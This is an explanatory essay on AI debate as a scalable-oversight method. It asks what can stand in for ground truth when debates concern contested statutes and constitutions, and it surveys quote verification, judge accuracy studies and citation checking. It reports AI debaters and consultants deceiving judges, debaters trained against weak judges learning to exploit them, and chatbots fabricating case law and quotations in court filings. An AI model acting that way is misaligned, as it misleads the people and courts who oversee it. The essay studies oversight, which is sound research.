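# Verified quotations and checkable claims in place of a right answer: AI debate about contested legal texts

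## What is AI debate, and why does it need something in place of a right answer?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers study debate as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check directly. Most experiments have used questions with a known right answer, such as questions about the plot of a short story. But lawyers often argue about questions that have no known right answer. Two lawyers can agree on every word of a constitution and on most of its history, and still disagree about what it requires.

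### The proposal of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two debaters. They see the same question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides who won. The judge's instructions can be as simple as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is meant for training, in which a system debates a copy of itself many times and learns to win. After training, it can answer questions without debating.

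Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska, the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the objection most likely to defeat the other's answer, so the judge follows a single line of argument to a statement they can assess, rather than seeing a full list of considerations for and against each place.

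This rewards honesty only if lying in the debate game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call that their central claim, and they treat it as something to test in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" also gives a theoretical argument, by analogy with computational complexity theory. It replaces the human judge with a fast procedure H that reads a short transcript and returns yes or no. If one debater makes a statement x about a question q and the other replies with y, the first debater can force a win exactly when some x exists for which H returns yes whatever the reply, or in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. More rounds add more alternations between ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all"). If the number of rounds can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with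 a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single system's answer can reach only NP, the class of problems where a yes answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly.

For example, a debater might state how many primes there are below a number so large that no judge could count them. The debater must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the disputed range until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

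The whole argument rests on the last step, and whether a number is prime doesn't depend on who is judging. But the theorem takes H as given. If a dispute comes down to a question on which reasonable judges differ, perfect play produces the answer implied by the particular judge's opinions, so the answer depends on who is judging. Irving and colleagues thought it easy to doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions while still believing it would work for telling a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog. Theorists have since worked on protocols with proofs of correctness, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which is part of that work, concedes that many tasks of interest have subjective or fuzzy descriptions.

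To find out whether an opposing debater helps the judge, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and the experimenters assign the adviser the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of the usual way of training language models on human ratings, where a model can learn to sound truthful to raters who can't tell the difference. Consultancy also resembles everyday use, because anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's position, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. Michael and colleagues' human judges were right ten percentage points more often after a debate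 between people than after a consultancy with a human adviser.

### What the right answer does

A figure like that depends on ground truth, an answer or fact that holds independently of the debate and can be used to check a verdict or claim. These experiments use ground truth to score the judge's verdict, to train or select judges, and to fix facts inside the debate.

The small experiment in the 2018 paper has all of them in view. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit. Each claimed a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge, which saw nothing else. With six pixels in total the honest player won on 88.9 percent of the pictures; the same judge, given six pixels at random, named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. The label on each picture told Irving and colleagues whether a verdict was right. Labels had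 also trained the judge beforehand. And the pixels were genuine, since a debater could choose which ones to reveal but could not forge any. (Choice alone was enough for some lies. Passing off a 5 as an 8 worked particularly well.)

The need for a right answer is clearest in scoring. In Michael and colleagues' study, debaters who had read a science-fiction story argued over a comprehension question before a judge who had not. The judge finished with a probability for each answer and received the score log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who ends at 80 percent on the correct answer after two extra rounds gets about −0.42. Without a known correct answer, this score can't be calculated. It is still possible to count wins, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did in *Debating with More Persuasive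 LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where they ranked AI debaters by how often judges sided with them. But to learn whether the more persuasive debaters also led judges to the truth, they needed labels showing which answers were correct. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still counts correct verdicts, after recording what judges believed before the debate to isolate its effect.

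Training and selecting judges depends less on having a known correct answer. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after every debate so that they could learn from mistakes, but Khan and colleagues deliberately avoided using labels. They cut their human judges from 30 to 21 based on how much the candidates agreed with one another and how well they explained their choices. I would be wary of using the same filter for a contested law, because lawyers who agree with one another may just share a view of how to read laws. A skewed panel matters more if its verdicts are used in training, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where the judge's verdict is the reward label for the stronger system.

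Both reading experiments let debaters quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were exact. A verified quotation is a passage that an outside check has confirmed to appear word for word in the stated source. Debaters need such evidence because, as Irving and colleagues had pointed out earlier, nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Khan and colleagues limit their results to settings where debaters can offer verified evidence, since otherwise the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right.

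For a legal example, suppose a town has the rule "No vehicles in the park", and the council wants to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. Legal philosophers often discuss this rule, and *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide written for the US Congress, opens with it. One debater quotes the rule. The other quotes its preamble, which in this imagined town gives the purpose as protecting people on foot from traffic. A program compares both passages with the official text and finds both exact. Both quotations are true and relevant, but the experimenters can't mark the judge's verdict against an answer key, as they could with the short story. Writing a key would require deciding whether a truck on a pedestal counts as a vehicle under the rule, which is the very question being debated.

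A controversial question can still have a known answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters argued over whether disputed factual claims were true, and the experimenters could mark the judges' verdicts right or wrong however strongly the judges felt. Khan and colleagues write of aligning models "in the absence of ground truth", but in their experiments only the judge lacked the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) come closer to the legal case in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion that had no answer key, so, as they acknowledge, they could not compute judge accuracy. They found that the judge favoured whoever spoke second when debaters took turns, but they could not tell which of those wins were mistakes.

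### Legal texts and how courts read them

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A constitution is the founding text that sets up the branches of government, including the legislature, and limits what they may do. In the United States, courts can strike down a statute that conflicts with the constitution. A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts follow or must at least take into account. In higher courts, several human judges usually hear a case together. The majority opinion, which most of them join, decides the case. A human judge who disagrees may publish a dissent, which is not binding and often quotes the same words as the majority but draws the opposite conclusion.

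Only some parts of a constitution are open to this kind of dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Modes of Constitutional Interpretation* (2018) contrasts the rule that a US president must be at least thirty-five with the Second Amendment, a single sentence that mentions both a "well regulated Militia" and a right of the people to keep and bear arms. The amendment can be read as giving that right to citizens generally or as making it depend on service in a militia. The Supreme Court chose the first reading in 2008, by five votes to four.

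Scoring an AI judge against the Court's ruling would measure how well it predicts the Court, which is useful to know but differs from how well it reads the text. The Court also reverses itself, as it did in 2022 when it overturned the constitutional right to abortion it had recognised in 1973. An AI judge that found this right in the Constitution would have been marked correct before the 2022 ruling and incorrect after it, even though the text had not changed.

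Many of these splits reflect a disagreement about interpretive method, a view of what determines a legal text's meaning. For statutes, Brannon describes two main camps. Textualists rely chiefly on the wording, and often on its ordinary meaning, which is what the words would convey to a competent ordinary reader. Purposivists prefer the reading that best advances the statute's purpose. Both camps believe they are carrying out the legislature's will. In the park example, a textualist might keep the truck out because it is a "vehicle", while a purposivist might let it in because a memorial endangers nobody.

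There are more methods for interpreting the US Constitution. Textualists again look to the plain meaning of the words, while originalists ask what the public understood them to mean at the founding. Many arguments start from precedent and extend the Supreme Court's earlier decisions to new facts. Pragmatists weigh the likely consequences of each reading. Interpreters who use moral reasoning read phrases such as "equal protection" as ideals that should guide how the phrases are applied. Others appeal to national ethos, drawing on the character of the nation and its institutions. Those who make structural arguments infer rules from the Constitution's overall design, such as the division of power between the states and the federal government. Arguments from historical practice rely on what Congress and presidents have long done. Human judges combine these methods in a single opinion, and the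 Congressional Research Service calls the debate over the proper sources of meaning unresolved.

### An AI system as interpreter

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes a loose group of scholars, lawyers and judges who already ask language models to settle questions of interpretation from real cases. A few of them would let models decide entire cases. The paper concludes that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

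In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action. The two models gave largely consistent answers, but both reversed themselves in every case when presented with standard counterarguments that a first-year law student could produce. Those models are long out of date, but it is still worth testing any AI judge for the same weakness, because a debate is made of counterarguments, and a judge that gives in to each one will side with whoever spoke last. Coan and Surden also propose a "law of conservation of judgment", which does not depend on the model. It states that value choices removed from one stage of interpretation reappear at another, such as in how someone frames the question.

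A ruling matters most when no later court could correct it. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how people might align a very capable AI system with a constitution, give it the power to enforce that constitution, and keep copies of the original system to check its successors. This arrangement could last indefinitely. Forethought compares it to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, two of the US Constitution's framers, and making their views decisive.

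Such a system would still face cases that the drafters never thought about. If it heard two AI advocates before ruling, the people living under the ruling would want to know whether the better argument had won, but they would have no right answer to compare it with. They could still check parts of the argument, such as whether the quoted clause exists, whether a word had the claimed sense when the drafters used it, and whether an earlier court decided what the advocate says it did.

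A checkable claim is a smaller statement within a dispute that people who disagree about the outcome would still settle the same way, using a procedure they agree on. The residue is whatever stays open once all the checkable claims are settled. In the park example, the wording of the rule and its preamble is checkable, and the residue includes whether the stated purpose may narrow the plain meaning of a word. That example is tiny and was invented to be hard. In a real dispute over a statute or constitution, with drafting records and decades of precedent, how much is checkable, and what is the residue?

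## How do quote-verification tools work, and how much did they help judges?

The simplest thing to check in a debate is whether a source contains the words a debater attributes to it. A computer can do this without understanding the source, and people who disagree about everything else have no reason to dispute the result. Michael et al. and Khan et al. built this check into their reading experiments, so they could count how often judges who saw verified quotations reached the right answer.

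### Matching a quotation to its source

In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the debaters were language models instructed to put tags around any words they quoted from the story. A short program removed punctuation and changed capitals to lower case in both the quotation and the story, then searched the story for an exact match. It replaced the debater's tags with new ones that marked the quotation as verified if it found a match and unverified if it didn't. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The program ignored anything a debater quoted without tags, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

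Both debaters could see the marks in later rounds and use them against each other. They were also instructed to point out when an opponent quoted nothing, so a debater could not safely avoid the check by never quoting.

The program requires a quotation to match the source's wording exactly but ignores almost everything else, including punctuation. In the park example, a debater who quoted the rule as "No cars in the park" would fail, because the rule says "vehicles". A debater who quoted only "vehicles in the park" would pass, because the rule contains those words in that order. The program does not check the surrounding text or who is speaking. It also does not perform a support check, which would test whether the passage supports the debater's claim. Ignoring punctuation does little harm with a short story, but lawyers sometimes argue about commas, so legal sources need their own checks.

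Michael and colleagues used people as debaters in their main experiment and limited how much they could quote. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, with at most 250 characters of certified quotations, which the judge saw in yellow. Both limits were doubled for a consultant. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters could together reveal at most about 1.8 percent of an average story in a round. In the transcripts, two numbers beside each quotation give its position in the story.

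The position numbers let a judge see how much a speaker had skipped. One consultancy concerned the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body doctors have altered to suit another planet. The consultant argued that the benefit was superhuman powers, and quoted half a sentence about the advantages of changeling bodies. The judge asked for the words that followed it, by position number, and kept asking over several rounds. The judge learned that high pay had attracted few volunteers, and that a law let convicts shorten their sentences by working as changelings. The judge then chose the other answer, efficient labour and reduced prison sentences, which was correct. Michael and colleagues note that few consultancies on tricky questions went so well.

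### How often the judges were right

The study had 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. Judges chose the right answer after 84 percent of the 154 debates between people and 74 percent of the 96 consultancies with a human adviser. They saw an average of 3.5 percent of the story in each debate.

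The quotations can't explain that ten-point gap, because consultants had the same tool and used it more. Judges in consultancies saw 5.8 percent of the story on average and still did worse. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived them 40 percent of the time. Michael and colleagues reviewed the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 52 percent of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. A consultant could quote accurately and still leave out the passage that mattered, while in a debate the opponent had a strong reason to quote it.

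One question appeared in every format and shows the difference between them. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents, and the question asks why. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The best evidence for the wrong answer is Pashkov's own remark to the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." A human consultant built a case on that line, and the judge ended up 60 percent confident in the wrong answer. In the debate between people, the opposing debater quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge ended up 99 percent confident in the right answer.

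Two AI debaters, both GPT-4, argued the same question and kept citing the line about the United States to support opposite answers. The judge called the exchange circular and ended it with 65 percent confidence in the right answer. Quote verification didn't help the judge choose between them, since both had quoted correctly. This is closer to a legal dispute, where both sides usually start from the same clause. The human debaters got past the repetition because the story contained another fact that favoured one side, but a statute's history might not contain such a fact.

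GPT-4 was a poor debater in general. Judges were right after 78 percent of its debates and 80 percent of its consultancies, a difference too small to draw a conclusion from. A pair of GPT-4 debaters used about a quarter of their quotation allowance each round, and 35 percent of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a second copy of the model, standing in for the judge, rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 78 percent after a consultancy and 88 percent after a debate. Model judges went from 48 percent unaided to 54 percent after a consultancy and 76 percent after a debate. The best model judge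 reached 92.5 percent when it could read the whole story. All these models are now several generations old, so the figures are better evidence about the procedure than about how accurately a current model would judge.

The human judges also reported how confident they were. When Khan and colleagues excluded verdicts from the ordinary debates with confidence below 75 percent, 65 percent of the verdicts remained, and 94 percent of those were right. This rule would be attractive in law, where a court or agency could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. But someone would first have to establish that confident judges are usually right, which requires an answer key. The relationship between confidence and accuracy isn't stable enough to assume. Michael and colleagues' judges worked on the same kind of story, and when they reported at least 95 percent confidence after a human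 debate, they were right 88 percent of the time.

### What the quotations added

Comparing debate with an unaided guess measures the combined effect of the quotations, the arguments and the opposition. To separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments, Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in three versions: with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. GPT-4-Turbo served as debater, consultant and judge throughout.

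Judges were least accurate when they saw only arguments, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They were most accurate when they saw only quotations, and much more accurate than when they saw both. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the debater with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues still used the combined version in their main experiments because it is more natural for human readers.

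This is the most direct evidence that verified quotations help, but it is discouraging for law in one respect. A well-chosen passage from these stories often answers the question by itself. The park rule and its preamble don't, so a legal debate also needs the debaters' arguments, which helped the wrong side in this test. The test used only a model as judge, so it is unclear whether people would have done better with bare quotations. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

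Marking a quotation as unverified helps only if the judge uses the mark, and at first the model judges didn't. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by relabelling one debater's verified quotations as unverified in finished transcripts. Under the original instructions, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, whichever debater they relabelled. They then rewrote the instructions to explain the marks more fully and to remind the judge of them while it reasoned. After that, accuracy stayed high when the wrong side's quotations were marked unverified and fell when the right side's were. The fall shows that the judge was now using the marks. It also shows that a faulty check would hurt honest debaters. One whose accurate quotation failed to match, perhaps over a misspelling, would lose credit in the same way as one who made a quotation up.

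Even with a tool that worked, debaters often chose the wrong passages to quote. Khan and colleagues read every debate that had ended in a wrong verdict, and in 67 percent of them the debater with the right answer had quoted poorly, often leaving out a passage from the story that clearly proved the point. Better models should choose better quotations, but they may not solve two less common problems. In 26 percent of the wrong verdicts, quotations could not easily demonstrate the right answer, and in 14 percent the right answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text (a verdict could have more than one problem). Legal arguments about purpose or structure depend on similar inferences.

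Khan and colleagues leave open what happens when the evidence is much larger than one short story, as in a scientific debate that draws on the published literature. They also point out that a strong model may know things from training that it can't trace to any source. A debater might therefore be right about eighteenth-century usage, for example, but have nothing to quote.

### Where the answer key came from

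All of these percentages depend on how Pang and colleagues (2022) built QuALITY, the collection of multiple-choice questions that both experiments used. Someone who had read the whole story wrote each question, with one right answer and three wrong ones. Three or five other people then tried to answer it with unlimited time to read the story, while another group had only 45 seconds with the story. Michael and colleagues kept a question only if every untimed reader answered it correctly and most of the timed readers did not. Khan and colleagues also required every untimed reader to rate the question as answerable and unambiguous.

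These filters select questions that are difficult in a hurry but easy for anyone who has read the story carefully. The results therefore come from a set of questions that excludes hard legal cases by design, since competent lawyers can read the same materials for as long as they want and still disagree about those. The filters would have excluded the Second Amendment question that divided the Supreme Court, and probably the memorial truck as well.

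A few ambiguous questions still got through. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the marked answer was correct. The debaters called it a toss-up between the two answers in 10 percent of the ratings and thought the marked answer was wrong in another 3 percent. Michael and colleagues estimate from this that even a perfectly informed judge would score only about 92.5 percent.

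In one of these debates, the answer key was wrong. The question asked for the specialties of the Red Doctor and the Green Doctor in a story about a medical ship, and the available answers were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The first debater opened with a verified quotation that gives the real answer, medicine and surgery, and told the judge that neither option was right. The debater then speculated about what the question writer had probably been thinking, and argued that someone might have mistaken the Red Doctor for a blood specialist because he handles blood tests. The confused judge chose "Unknown" at 60 percent, which was scored as correct even though the quotation had shown it to be false.

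Michael and colleagues discuss how debates over ambiguous or mistaken questions became arguments about what the question writer had in mind and what errors they were likely to make, because the writer's marked answer decided the score. The participants knew this, and some argued accordingly. If court rulings were the answer key in a legal debate, debaters would have the same reason to argue about how the court was likely to vote, even if that had little to do with the statute.

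Michael and colleagues suggest that a system answering real users should settle ambiguous questions according to the judge's own situation, values and goals, which the debaters could ask about. They warn that a debater might talk the judge into a framing that works against the judge's interests. The suggestion makes sense when the question is about the asker's own affairs. But a statute binds many people besides the judge, and how far a judge's values should influence its meaning is often in dispute.

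Some of their findings about wrong verdicts would be useful even without an answer key. In 25 percent of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 21 percent, the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent's arguments. An observer can spot both faults in a transcript without knowing who should have won, and the rules of a legal debate could forbid judges from stopping after one round. Other faults are harder to recognise. In 29 percent of the wrong verdicts, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held. That would be hard to identify in a debate on a contested question of constitutional law, because the two sides will disagree about which intuitions are false.

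### Debate without a hidden text

In both reading experiments, the judge couldn't see the story and so had a lot to learn from the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge. It used nine sets of questions, with AI models as both debaters and judges. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and a tool checked whether quoted passages appeared in it. The other six sets had no article and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. One of those six included images in its questions.

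When the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest was more accurate after a debate than when answering alone. Without a hidden article, most of this benefit disappeared. On the five text-only sets, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, less accurate. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that when the debaters and judge were the same model and had the same information, debate beat simpler ways of questioning the model on only one of ten standard tests.

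Kenton and colleagues used the quotation tool only in tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, so differences between tasks can't be attributed to the tool alone. A judge who can't see the article can learn from debaters whether or not a program checks their quotes. The results show that debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but not how much of that help comes from verification.

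Kenton and colleagues also let the judges read the article themselves, without any debate, and every judge did best that way. This suggests that verified quotations add little when a judge can read the whole legal text, such as a one-sentence amendment or a short park rule. They should be worth more when the record is too long to read, as with decades of court decisions or the papers of a drafting convention.

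Judges in law also tend to have opinions before they start. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges mostly started undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of cases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, deals with judges who begin with a view, and its debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over facts about little-known scientific and technological developments. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s held back an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

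The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. In the experiment that tested an ordinary debate with a single judge, accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent afterwards. Consultancy did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change well within chance. So an opponent can improve human judgment even when there is no document for a program to check. The 57.6 percent accuracy after debate is still far below the 88 percent that Khan and colleagues reported, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the lack of quotations. Confidence was also a weaker guide to accuracy, since only 74 percent of judges who reported at least 75 percent confidence were right.

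Model judges gave mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, no better than chance.

Part of the explanation may be a finding by Elasky and colleagues (2026), cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, that when the debaters have no private information, debate helps only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experimenters can test for that on questions of fact, but not on hard legal cases, because nobody has a list of the right answers.

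Training debaters on a judge's verdicts, as in "Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models", reinforces whatever arguments win. When Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematical reasoning with a weaker model as judge, accuracy improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A quotation tool would remove one such weakness, because a training program can automatically penalise any quotation that doesn't match its source. It would not stop debaters from learning to mislead the judge with genuine quotations.

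## What does it take to verify a quotation from a legal source, and can a verified one mislead?

The debaters in the reading experiments quoted from one short story, and the program that checked their quotations already had the right copy. Legal debaters would quote from millions of court decisions and statutes. Many contain the words of several people who disagree, and some are no longer law. A judge needs answers to six questions before relying on a legal quotation, and an exact match answers only one.

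| Check | How a debater's quotation about the park could fail | What can do the check |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | It comes from an invented court case about the park | A program, by looking the case up |
| The words match | It reads "No cars in the park" | A program, by comparing text |
| The court or legislature is speaking | It comes from a dissent, or from the losing side's argument | A program if the source labels its parts, otherwise a reader or an AI model |
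| The law is still in force | The council repealed the rule last year | A program with an up-to-date index, though lawyers dispute some cases |
| The passage supports the claim | The debater cites the rule to show that the council may tow a parked car | A reader or an AI model, though lawyers dispute some cases |
| The context does not reverse it | The next sentence exempts memorials | A reader or an AI model can find the context, but lawyers often dispute its effect |

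### Errors in court filings

In 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, sanctioned two lawyers who had skipped these checks and filed a brief (a written argument) that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a database of court decisions that deal with false material from AI. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes mostly to better models and tools.

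The true number is higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many errors escape notice and that courts don't mention all the ones they notice. Most rulings come from state trial courts and never reach the databases that Charlotin and others can search.

Charlotin sorts the errors into invented material, false quotations, misrepresented sources and overturned law. Invented cases are still the largest group. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53 percent were invented citations, 26 percent misrepresented a real case and 20 percent were false quotations.

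In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote for the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. The brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. It cited one real case as reversing a penalty against a lawyer, when the decision had upheld one. The LawDistrict figures don't contradict the court's remark, because invented cases are the easiest errors to catch and so will be over-represented among detected errors.

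Specialist research tools make mistakes too, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in tools that included products from LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial legal databases. An answer counted as an error if it was wrong or if its cited source didn't support it. These products have changed since the tests, so the rates may be out of date.

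Courts differ on whether they need new rules. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filings to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit had considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that its existing rules were enough. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes an April 2026 Sixth Circuit holding that lawyers must verify both the citations and the propositions they submit. Lawyers must therefore check whether a source supports the claim, which is much harder than checking whether it exists.

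Asking an AI model to fix its own quotations is no substitute for checking them against the source. A lawyer in Louisiana learned from a clerk that a draft contained fabricated quotations, asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

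### Finding the source and matching the words

A citation to a US court decision usually gives a volume, a series of printed reports and a page, so a program can look it up. CourtListener, a free collection of court records, has a tool that checks citations against more than 18 million on file and flags those it can't find. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, stresses that the tool shows only that a case exists. Someone still has to read the case to learn whether it supports the point.

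In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how well AI agents do the whole job. They sorted the errors in real filings into five types and planted examples of each in excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022, when few lawyers could have used AI. They also added 300 AI-written summaries of court rulings. The agents could search CourtListener and the web. The table gives the share of errors that three of the systems caught.

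| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% | 58.1% |
| The citation belongs to a different case | 100% | 83.8% | 49.1% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| The quotation is inexact | 95.2% | 71.7% | 31.0% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% | 45.8% |

GPT-5 caught the most errors but also raised many false alarms. Only 41 percent of the passages it flagged contained an error, compared with 76 percent for Claude Code. In a debate, false alarms would hurt honest debaters, as Khan and colleagues' relabelling test showed.

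Many false alarms came from gaps in the free databases. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and Claude Code 11 percent. A checking tool for legal debates should therefore have a separate mark for sources it can't find, so that the judge doesn't assume they were invented.

A simple program should be better than a model at checking a quotation's wording. Liu and colleagues made their misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, and an exact comparison with the full text would catch every such change. But the program often wouldn't have the full text. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, partly because official page numbers often appear only in commercial databases.

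A failed match doesn't prove dishonesty either. The agents found more than ten slips that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. One lawyer had quoted a court as calling something "so theoretical and broad" when the court had written "so abstract and sweeping". The program also needs to allow for the brackets and dots that lawyers use to show they have changed or shortened a quotation.

### Who is speaking, and is it still law?

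A court decision usually describes both sides' arguments before it rules, and a dissent often appears in the same document. Publishers also add headnotes, which are short summaries by their editors and have no legal force. A program can therefore find an exact match for a quotation that is credited to the court but states a view the court rejected.

In 2023, Judge Castel attached a copy of one of ChatGPT's invented cases to a ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis both initially included the invented case's full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days, according to UNC Law Library. Until then, a program searching either database for a quotation from the invented case would have found it word for word inside a genuine federal ruling.

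AI models can usually tell a majority opinion from a dissent. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, along with short claims about them. Some claims credited the majority's ruling to the dissent, or the reverse. The models rejected 86 percent of these on average, and the two weakest rejected 77 percent. If publishers labelled where each opinion begins and ends, a program could check which opinion a quotation comes from without using a model. It would still need help recognizing sentences in which the majority sets out an argument before rejecting it.

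Lawyers check whether a decision is still good law with a citator, an index of how later courts have treated it. The established citators require paid subscriptions, though the non-profit behind CourtListener is building a free one. For statutes, the equivalent is a record of amendments and repeals. These records usually settle the question, but a dispute over the wording can become a dispute over whether the law still exists.

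This happened in *U.S. National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1993. A 1916 statute allowed national banks in towns of up to 5,000 people to sell insurance. The statute amended several older laws at once and put the new text for each in quotation marks. As printed, the marks placed the insurance provision inside a section of one older law. Congress rewrote that section in 1918 and left the provision out, which seemed to repeal it. The official code of federal statutes had omitted the provision since 1952 for this reason, although Congress and the banking regulators kept treating it as law.

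The Supreme Court held unanimously that whoever drafted the 1916 statute had put the quotation marks in the wrong place. It concluded from the statute's structure, language and subject matter that the provision belonged to a different law, which the 1918 rewrite had not changed. The provision was therefore still in force.

A matching program would have confirmed the printed text, including its misplaced punctuation marks, and a search of the official code would have shown a repeal. The program in the reading experiments ignored punctuation, so it could not have detected the problem. The parties were arguing about what the provision allowed, and neither had raised the apparent repeal, which the appeals court noticed on its own. Opposing debaters can also share a mistaken assumption, and then neither has a reason to challenge it.

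### Does the passage support the claim?

Demir and Canbaz built their test mainly for the support check. The best of their seven models classified 97 percent of 3,396 claims correctly, and all but one reached at least 90 percent. The models wrongly accepted 4 percent of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 15 percent of those it neither supported nor contradicted. A debater could exploit this by adding a plausible but unsupported detail to an otherwise accurate account of a case.

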